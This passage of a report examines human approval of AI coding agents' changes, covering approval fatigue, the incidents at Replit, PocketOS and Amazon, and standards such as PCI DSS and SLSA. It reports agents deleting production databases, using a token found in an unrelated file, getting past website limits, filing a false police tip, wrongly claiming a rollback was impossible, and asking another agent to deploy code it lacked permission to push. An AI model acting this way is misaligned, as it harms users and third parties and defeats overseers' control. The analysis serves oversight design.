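The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Nearly all of that time may be waiting, so the increase doesn't mean reviewers read for longer. The study shows that people approved agents' changes more often as they gained experience, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

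The result from Yu and colleagues is also compatible with the decline in unreviewed merges. They studied what regular reviewers did when they reviewed a change, whereas *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* measured whether anyone had reviewed the change at all. More changes could be getting a review while each review gets lighter.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on blog posts and forum threads, some of which describe reviewers reading less closely and others more closely. One writer said of engineers with hundreds of AI-generated changes to review that "they're skimming, not reading". Another treated AI code like the work of an overconfident junior and said, "I read every line like it's a puzzle". These are opinions, many from people with something to sell, but they suggest that an average across reviewers may combine two quite different groups.

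### Permission prompts

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from a smaller decision, whether to let an agent run its next command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

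The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

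Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for turning the classifier on by default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose own files were at risk, and real users may do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

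Many users respond to approval prompts by getting rid of them, so a policy that requires too many approvals can result in none at all. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and 43% had one broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste or a change of mind, but they show that people who click through commands will still stop and disagree when they care about the question.

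Approving a pull request is partly like approving a plan and partly like approving a command. Pull requests come up less often than permission prompts, each covers a finished piece of work, and the approval leaves the reviewer's name in the history. But a reviewer who gets twenty similar changes a day, nearly all of them fine, is in much the same position as the testers.

### Rubber stamp or triage

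A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the change contained. Triage means looking quickly at each change to decide how much attention it needs, then reading the risky ones properly and approving the rest. Both produce many fast approvals without comments. Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that the history looks the same whether someone understood a change, glanced at it or let a rule merge it. Voss also defends quickly approving a trusted colleague's small change as a sensible use of limited attention.

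The overall approval rate can't separate the two. If p is the share of changes that are faulty, then:

Approval rate = (1 − p) × (approval rate for sound changes) + p × (approval rate for faulty changes)

Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and two reviewers each approve 98% of the sound ones. The first also approves 98% of the faulty changes, for an overall approval rate of 98%. The second approves only 40% of the faulty changes, for an overall rate of 95.1%. Their approval rates differ by only about three points, even though the second reviewer stops 60% of the faulty changes and the first stops 2%.

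Long runs of approvals are equally ambiguous. Yu and colleagues suggest flagging them for a second look. A careful reviewer who approves 95% of changes has a 21% chance of approving all of any given 30 changes, so a long run is a reason to recheck some of the changes but not to accuse the reviewer.

At He and colleagues' company, reviewers kept commenting on as many changes as before, and reverts did not become more common relative to the volume of changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent changes introduced bugs no more often than people's did. These findings are consistent with competent triage, but they don't show that reviewers chose the right changes to approve quickly. If the agents' code was mostly good, rubber-stamping would have produced similar numbers.

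A team could test whether reviewers give riskier changes more attention by comparing the share of silent approvals for changes to the payment code with the share for changes to the help pages, among pull requests of similar size. The share should be far lower for the payment code if reviewers are triaging, and about equal if they are rubber-stamping. The practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed said they would triage in this way, but their answers may not match what they do, and a polished description written by an agent could make a bad change look well justified.

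A very short reading time can show that a reviewer didn't read all of a large change, since nobody can read 400 lines in 20 seconds, but ten seconds may be enough for a corrected typo. GitHub's timestamps show when a review arrived, not how long it took, so a team would need a tool that records how long the reviewer had the change open.

To tell whether reviewers are approving more changes out of habit or earned trust, a team also needs to know whether the incoming code is getting better. It could run one fixed version of an AI reviewer on every change before people see it, and track how often it finds serious problems. If serious problems become rarer as the approval rate rises, the reviewers may be right to relax. If the approval rate keeps rising after a new model starts producing worse code, they have probably stopped checking the changes.

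A random audit is a more direct way to check whether reviewers are letting serious faults through. A second person, who doesn't know the first verdict, carefully reads a sample of changes approved without comment. If 100 of them contain no serious fault, the rate among all such changes is probably below about 3%. That result wouldn't show that the first reviewer helped, because the agents' code may already have been good.

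Planting faults, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, measures the reviewer separately from the code. A precise result takes many trials, because if reviewers catch 3 of 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could be from about 3% to 38%. The team would also have to make sure that no planted fault could merge, and reviewers would have to accept that some of the changes they spend time on are tests.

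## What has gone wrong when agents acted without approval

Most of the best-known accidents with coding agents happened on live systems and didn't involve merging code. For example, an agent deleted a database it had access to, or submitted an online form it should not have sent. A rule about merging doesn't affect such actions. Other cases are relevant to the rule because a person stopped an agent's change or followed bad advice from an AI.

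### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was partway through what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment with Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs apps. The agent could edit the app's code, and because Replit didn't yet separate test data from live data automatically, it could also change the production database, which holds the live data. The agent deleted that database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025).

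The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin soon reported, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund. According to Fortune (2025), Masad also announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code.

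Lemkin's instruction was a kind of approval rule, but nothing enforced it the way GitHub enforces approvals on a protected branch. An enforced merge rule wouldn't have saved the data either, because the agent deleted it with a database command that never went through a pull request. If testing and production had used separate databases, the same command would probably have destroyed only test data.

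### PocketOS and a token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent destroyed the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, according to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

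The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway accepted it for deletions too. The volume contained the live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

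The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the incident, but the rental companies had already had a weekend of emergency work.

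Cursor's agent also had written rules, including one against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a request to a cloud provider, though its purpose clearly does. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

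Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault for the token's broad access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project and that PocketOS had used an account-wide one, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Apart from a login system for outside apps, the narrower options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. A token for the production project might therefore still have been able to delete the volume, even if Crane needed it only for web addresses.

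Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used Railway's API, where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab explains that Railway built the API for scripts and for people who knew why they were running a command, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

PocketOS could have required three approvals for every merge and still lost the same data.

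### Amazon's cost tool

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

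Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had set up an account role with the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to the company, the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second outage involving AI.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. A role with too much access can let an agent delete something it should never have been able to touch. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done so too, but a person might not have chosen to.

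Of the live-system accidents, this is the one that an approval might most plausibly have prevented. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. If the two-person rule had applied to the deletion, two people would have had to agree to delete an environment that customers were using, and one of them would probably have asked why. A merge rule would have helped only if Kiro had to make the change through a pull request.

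Amazon's safeguards afterwards included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which a merge rule may not restrict.

### An engineer who followed bad advice

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious outages in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a dispute over the cause. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and somebody had deleted that line before the meeting.

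Amazon replied that none of the outages it reviewed at the meeting involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Both accounts could be accurate, since the deleted line covered several months of incidents and Amazon's denial covered one week.

Amazon says the AI only gave advice and a person decided to act on it. This is close to text-only use, the strictest of the three arrangements, and it did not prevent the outage. A second reviewer would probably have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have, so better containment would have limited the damage, whoever made the decision. The company says it has updated its internal guidance.

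It is unclear whether Amazon responded with a new approval rule. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote to staff about requiring more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg cites CNBC's report that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, or Amazon and the news reports may be describing the same measures differently. Either way, Amazon isn't a reliable example of a company that tightened approval and saw fewer outages.

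Another possible explanation for Amazon's troubles is job cuts. Engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day, the newspaper notes in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. If they are right, requiring sign-off from senior engineers would add to the work of an already stretched staff.

Bad changes also get through ordinary code review. Clinton writes that Anthropic's new automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site, claude.ai. People had presumably reviewed much of that code before the bugs reached customers. The estimate is the company's own, made in hindsight, and it implies that the new processes would have missed the other two-thirds.

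### Actions on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

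Few of these were coding tasks. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. They matter here because coding agents often run on the same model and have the same internet access.

The clearest example is a false tip to the police. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted its form, saying it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police first learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had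 never reached them.

The tip never reached investigators because it was labeled as spam, so nobody had to undo anything. If it had reached them, they could not have recovered the hours they spent on it the way a developer can revert a commit. The police department said companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Merge approval would have been irrelevant because there was no code to merge. Anthropic responded by changing its training. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to PyTorchKR, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company doesn't rely on clear instructions alone.

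### When approval is the obstacle

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The agent at PocketOS did much the same when its credentials failed. This matters for merge rules because a required approval is another restriction that keeps an agent from finishing its task.

Anthropic's incident-response agent, which lacked permission to deploy code, tried to get around that restriction by asking another Claude instance to push a fix. According to Clinton, the agent did this on its own initiative after a model upgrade, and a human review stopped the attempt.

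The rule worked because the second agent's change also had to pass human review. If the company had only told the first agent not to deploy, the request might have succeeded, since the first agent never deployed anything itself. Clinton advises limiting access and actions rather than relying on instructions or on beliefs about what a model can do.

It is less clear how much harm the review prevented. Clinton does not describe the fix, which may have been good. In that case the review took some time and prevented only a breach of the company's process. Stopping the breach still had some value, because a bad fix could have gone through the same way.

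These cases look like mistakes and workarounds, but an agent could also sabotage its developers' work deliberately. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the company's summer 2025 models.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table shows a rough judgement of what three safeguards would have done in each case. Narrower access means the agent or employee could reach only what the task required.

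| Incident | Approval of each merge | Approval of each command | Narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's database | No effect | Probably prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| PocketOS's database | No effect | Probably prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
| Amazon's cost tool | Helps only if the change needs a merge | Probably prevents the deletion | Prevents the deletion |
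| Outdated wiki at Amazon | Helps only if a reviewer spots the bad advice | Little effect, since a person had already decided | Might limit the outage |
| False police tip | No effect | Probably prevents the submission | Prevents the submission |
| Anthropic's request for a fix | Human review did stop it | Probably prevents the request | Prevents it if the agent can't contact other agents |

The "probably" entries assume that the person reads the command. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted dangerous command. The request at PocketOS identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so someone approving it could easily have assumed, as the agent did, that it was test data. A request that said "delete the production database" might have stood out more than the planted commands did.

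Narrower access doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it makes the agent less useful. An agent without live access can't restart a failed server at three in the morning, and an evaluation without internet access is a poorer test of how a model behaves online. Delaying deletions limits the agent less. With Railway's new 48-hour window, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion as soon as someone noticed it, and the agent would still have had all the access it needed for its task.

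An organisation can also extend its merge rule to cover live systems. If servers and databases can be changed only through files in the shared code, an agent can delete one only by proposing the deletion in a pull request. For this to work, the organisation has to remove every other way to change them, including forgotten access tokens in unrelated files. Reviewers then have another kind of change to understand, and a deletion may look harmless in a configuration file, but a person sees the request before it takes effect.

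The cases provide little evidence about the harm that automatic merging would cause. None of them clearly shows an agent merging its own faulty code and harming customers as a result. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed blamed outages on AI-generated commits, but it's unclear whether anyone had reviewed those commits.

### Why incident lists give no rate

A company deciding whether to drop an approval would like to know how often agents cause damage without one. The calculation is simple:

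Incident rate = harmful actions / all actions agents took without approval

Public incident lists can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they include only some of the failures and don't count how often agents acted. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS became public because a customer and a founder posted about them, and the Kiro outage became public because employees talked to a newspaper. Anthropic published its own cases, but a company that finds a similar problem in its logs may fix it and tell nobody. No list records the millions of times an agent cleaned up a test database correctly, or the bad commands that a person refused.

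Entries in incident databases can be unreliable. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. The AI Incident Database's entry for Kiro combines press reports, a blog post and Amazon's denial that AI was to blame. Including the incident is reasonable, but anyone counting AI accidents still has to decide whether Amazon is right.

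Even a company with its own complete records can get very different rates depending on which transcripts it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, closely reviewed 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

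| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from the first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million with signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million from the wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, although they are based on nearly the same incidents. The highest most closely reflects the conditions in which the incidents happened, because all four occurred in tests from one outside partner that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. None of the three rates would apply to a company whose agents fix invoices. They also aren't rates per action, because a transcript can contain anything from one action to thousands.

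A growing list doesn't show that agents are becoming more dangerous either. People are using agents far more, and incidents would rise with use even if each agent became somewhat safer. Lists of AI incidents also can't show how agents compare with people, who delete production databases too. Lemkin recalled a technical chief's first rule, which was never to touch the production database, and that rule predates agents.

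Incident lists also over-represent accidents that people notice quickly and can easily explain. When a database disappears in nine seconds, people notice within minutes and can find the command in the agent's log. Faulty merged code may look like any other bug. If an agent's date fix confused American customers for two months, the shop would correct it and probably never report it as an AI incident. Most organisations in the 2025 data also still had people authorise merges, so automatically merged changes had few chances to cause accidents. The small number of known accidents from merged code is therefore weak evidence that merging without approval is safe.

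## What an approval achieves when the reviewer barely reads the change

A reviewer who approves 98% of all changes, faulty or not, will stop almost no mistakes. But organisations also require approval for other reasons. An approval attaches a person's name to a change, leaves a record, gives somebody a chance to refuse, makes a single stolen account less useful and may encourage authors to take care. Some of these benefits depend much less than others on careful reviewing.

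### What remains without careful reading

Of the benefits of an approval, the record suffers least when the reviewer barely reads the change. GitHub stores who approved which version and when, which helps people investigate an outage even if the approver read nothing. But the record can be wrong about who approved a change if someone else used the account. For 71 merges at Bashi AI, the log lists Manji as the approver, although an agent submitted the approvals.

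A team can also keep a good record without requiring approvals. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a project protects its software from tampering. From Level 2 up, its *Source* standard requires a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, but it doesn't require a second person's review until Level 4.

Naming a responsible person helps if that person can answer questions about the change, fix it and decide whether to undo it. A reviewer who glanced at it for ten seconds can do little of this. The person who gave the agent the task and the person who maintains that part of the program usually know more, and a company can make either of them responsible without requiring an approval for each change.

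Being able to refuse a change is still somewhat useful to a reviewer who barely reads the code, because they may learn of a problem in another way. Someone who reads only the title of the invoice fix, "Use British date format", might remember the American customers. A colleague might mention that the shop is freezing changes before a big sale, or an AI reviewer might flag a fault the person would have missed. Being able to refuse is of little use if the reviewer ignores such warnings or approves the change before they arrive.

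The approval protects less well against a stolen account. It stops a thief with one developer's password from merging malicious code at once, because a second person must first approve the pull request. But if that person approves 98% of malicious changes too, the thief nearly always succeeds. The account's real owner has only a short delay in which they may notice a pull request they never wrote.

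Authors who expect criticism have a reason to test their changes and keep them small. Near-automatic approval weakens that reason, and authors may even take less care if they assume the reviewer will catch what they missed. Reviewers can preserve some of the incentive without reading code by setting conditions. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 66.5% of practitioners wanted tests to pass before they reviewed an AI-written change, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. But an agent can write a clear description in seconds, so a clear description is weaker evidence of care than it used to be.

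### Separation of duties

Many approval rules come from separation of duties, a principle older than software. It means that no one person may both make a change and release it, just as many companies don't let the employee who enters an invoice also pay it. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS; PCI SSC, 2024) gives two reasons for the principle. A second person may catch errors, and two people would have to collude to hide a fraud.

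The second reason holds up somewhat better when reviewers are careless. Suppose a dishonest employee tries to get ten malicious changes past a colleague who has only a 2% chance of stopping each one. The chance of at least one being stopped is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the colleague has a 10% chance of stopping each change, it is about 65%. An employee who would lose their job if caught might not take either risk. An agent has no job to lose, so the risk of being caught deters only the people who direct it.

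Agents also make it easier for one person to control two accounts. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes an attacker who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another. One of the accounts may belong to a bot the attacker can influence. The draft suggests barring bots from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

A developer who tells an agent what to write and then approves the result is in the same position, even with good intentions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that this is common on GitHub. GitHub restores the separation between author and reviewer by not counting the approval of whoever assigned the task to Copilot. Adding an AI reviewer does not restore it if the same developer can change that reviewer's instructions.

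### What the standards require

Companies often refer to three sets of requirements when they discuss code approval. PCI DSS applies to businesses that handle payment card data. SOC 2 is a type of report in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls, usually because its customers want assurance. SLSA is voluntary, and projects use it to show others how they protect their code.

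| | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | SOC 2 | SLSA 1.2, Source Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Review of custom code before release, and documented approval of production changes | Controls for authorising, testing and approving changes | Agreement of two trusted people to each change |
| Can an AI reviewer satisfy it? | Probably the review, but not management approval under the council's guidance | Possibly, if the company's controls allow it and the auditor accepts them | No |
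| Can the agent's operator satisfy it alone? | Unclear, but it would defeat the purpose | Depends on the company's controls | No, but the operator can be one of the two |

The operator here is the person who gave the agent its task.

PCI DSS is stricter about human review than about automated review. Businesses must have their custom software reviewed for security weaknesses before release, and the review may be manual, automated or both. In a manual review, the reviewer must know about secure coding and cannot be the author, and management must approve the result. "Management" means a person with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review involves at least three people. An AI reviewer would presumably count as an automated process, so these conditions would not apply.

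A separate requirement calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties" before a change reaches production. It does not define those parties as human, although the accompanying guidance refers to individuals with suitable authority and knowledge. PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, is clearer on this point, stating that AI systems cannot take on responsibility, so they should not give management-level approval, and companies should not automate the whole path from writing code to deploying it.

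These principles are guidance and mostly not binding. They also allow some automation, since an AI system may inform a person's decision and then carry it out. For software patches, the council accepts human authorisation ranging from blanket approval to separate approval for each machine, depending on the risk. A company might argue for similar blanket approval of harmless code changes, but the council does not propose this.

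PCI DSS doesn't specify who the author is when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, its operator could serve as the independent reviewer. If the operator is the author, someone else has to review the change. The second reading fits the purpose of independent review better, because the first would let one person direct a malicious change and also review it.

A silent approval might satisfy an assessor who looks only for a name and a date, but it's poor evidence that anyone looked for security weaknesses. PCI DSS also lets companies design their own controls if these achieve a stated objective. For manual code review, the objective is a process that people cannot bypass and that "is effective at discovering security vulnerabilities". If anyone measured the results, a company that relied on a reviewer who stopped 2% of faults would not meet that objective. The guidance recommends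 monitoring reviewers' workload because reviewing code is tiring.

PCI DSS version 4.0.1 dates from June 2024. It was still the council's working version in July 2026, when *Mapping PCI DSS v4.0.1 to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* (Malone, 2026) announced a guide linking the two.

SOC 2 gives companies more choice in how they review changes. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which date from 2017, and revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. One criterion requires companies to authorise, test and approve changes, and another calls for them to consider separation of duties when they grant access. Neither mentions pull requests or requires a second person to read each change.

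A company describes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they meet the criteria. In the more demanding type of report, the auditor also tests whether staff followed the controls over a period of months. If a control requires an engineer other than the author to approve every change, the auditor may pick some merged changes and look for the approvals. A change that only an AI approved would count as an exception. The company could rewrite the control to allow AI approval, perhaps with logs and spot checks, but would then have to convince the auditor that the new control still met the criteria.

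This kind of audit can easily miss rubber-stamping, because a careful approval and a careless one look the same in the records.

SLSA is the clearest of the three about who must approve. At Level 4, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to each change to a protected branch, and SLSA defines a trusted person as a human authorised by the organisation to propose and approve changes. A person who uploads a change counts as one of the two, so one other person has to review it, while an agent's change needs two human reviewers. The operator can be one of them, but a repository that accepts an agent's pull request after one human approval seems to fall short of Level 4 on a strict reading.

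Organisations may exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, provided that no single person can change the robot's identity or code. Examples include Dependabot, which updates the outside packages a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. A coding agent might literally meet this condition, since a developer who gives it instructions doesn't alter the agent's own code. But that developer can still get it to write almost anything, and two-person review is supposed to prevent one person from having that control.

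A project can meet even Level 4, SLSA's highest level, with reviewers who approve everything without reading it carefully. Two people must agree to each change, but SLSA only recommends that their review cover security. It lists "rubber stamping" among the threats it does not currently address, along with two trusted people colluding and a reviewer falling for bad code that looks harmless.

### The EU AI Act

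The EU AI Act addresses careless oversight more directly, but it does not cover coding agents as such. Article 14, on human oversight, applies to high-risk AI systems, which are mainly systems for listed purposes and safety components of certain regulated products. The listed purposes include hiring, grading exams, assessing credit and controlling borders, but not writing software.

Providers of high-risk systems must let the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

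If a company uses an agent to write a program that ranks job applicants, Article 14 applies to the finished program. A recruiter has to be able to overrule its rankings, but the article doesn't require an engineer to approve every pull request. The Act does require two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

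The Act sensibly focuses on awareness, but awareness may not be enough. A reviewer who understands automation bias can still have forty changes to approve in a morning, and too little time to read each one carefully.

### Who bears the cost and the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens when people supervise machines they can barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

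One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over amid confusing signals. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only pilot error leaves out how the automation put them in that position.

A code reviewer can be in a similar position. At the company He and colleagues studied, management set a target of doubling output, and the load on each reviewer doubled. If a fault gets through under such conditions, the log records who approved it but not who decided how many changes that person had to approve. PCI SSC recommends that one individual be ultimately responsible for an AI system's actions. This prevents everyone from blaming each other, but it's unfair if that individual can't slow the work down or reject changes.

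Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error. That explanation only partly fits Elish's idea, because whoever set the permissions had real control over them, but less control over what the agent then did.

In the 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.8% of practitioners reported seeing more pull requests that needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. In 43% of 128 usable comments on the effort involved, respondents complained that low-effort AI submissions shifted debugging and checking onto them. One respondent said that a change that saves its author ten minutes can take the reviewer an hour.

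Many respondents wanted the submitter to take responsibility. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Of 195 usable responses about how AI had changed their communication, 28.7% mentioned this kind of human ownership.

All the respondents had reviewed code, so it isn't surprising that many placed responsibility on the person submitting it. Developers who mostly submit AI-written changes might see it differently. The researchers also asked what reviewers expected of submitters, not whom a company had blamed after a failure, so the survey can't show whether reviewers have become moral crumple zones.

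The respondents said they would be stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. When asked about a restructuring of code that should not change what it does, 52.3% said they would probably accept a human-written version without further explanation if it had passed its tests, compared with 19.7% for an AI-written version. The true gap may be smaller, because the AI question always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation. Silent approval is common, so people may also be less strict when they have a long queue than they say they are in a survey.

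### Whether empty approval is worse than none

Elish is concerned with the person who takes the blame, while Green (2022) is more concerned with what officials can justify by having such a person. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies and argues that they have two flaws. People are often unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because officials can point to the human overseer as a reason to use software they could not otherwise justify.

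A software company could make the same mistake. Suppose its managers let agents change the payment code only because a person must approve every change. If that person approves everything, the managers have accepted a risk they would have refused had they known. They may also have spent less on tests or left the agents with too much access because they were counting on the reviewer. The approval would then be worse than none, because without it the managers might have looked for protection that worked.

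Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies, which would have to show, before relying on human oversight, that the algorithm suits the task and that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. A software team could similarly test whether its reviewers catch planted faults before counting their approval as a safeguard.

Green's first claim is less convincing for code review in general. Many of the policies concern predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which an official often can't check when making the decision. A code reviewer can run the code, and reviewers in experiments found a good share of the planted flaws, especially when they knew what to look for. The claim applies much better to a reviewer who no longer examines the changes.

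Defenders of approval can argue that an approver can be useful without being good at finding faults. If a test, a colleague or an AI reviewer finds a problem, somebody needs the authority to stop the change, and somebody needs to be accountable if the change goes through and fails. Human review stopped the Anthropic agent that asked another Claude instance to push a fix. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a maintainer who refused malicious code even though an agent had used fake identities to press for approval, but that maintainer was clearly paying attention.

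This reply is right about the power to stop a change, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each one. A company can name someone to answer for an agent's work and let that person switch the agent off, which PCI SSC already recommends. Requiring approval before the merge also gives somebody a chance to object before a harmful change joins the shared code. This helps if warnings arrive in time and the reviewer acts on them. If reviewers approve within seconds, or if managers treat every refusal as a delay that needs explaining, the company has someone to blame but very little protection from harmful changes.

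## When a human approval is worth its delay

Requiring human approval delays every change, but it prevents harm only when a change is bad and the reviewer stops it. Whether it is worth the delay therefore depends on the kind of change. Two short calculations, one for the delay and one for the harm, show which facts matter most, though nobody has measured all of them.

### How long a change waits

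The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes changes in order of arrival. Let m be the number of changes the reviewer can handle in a day, a the average number that arrive in a day, and W the average number of days from a change's arrival to the end of its review. On average there are a × W changes in the queue, because each one stays for W days. A new change has to wait for all of these and then for its own review, at 1/m of a day each, so W = (a × W + 1) / m. Solving for W gives:

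W = 1 / (m − a)

For a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to finish review | Changes open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 days | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 12 | No stable average | Backlog grows by 2 a day |

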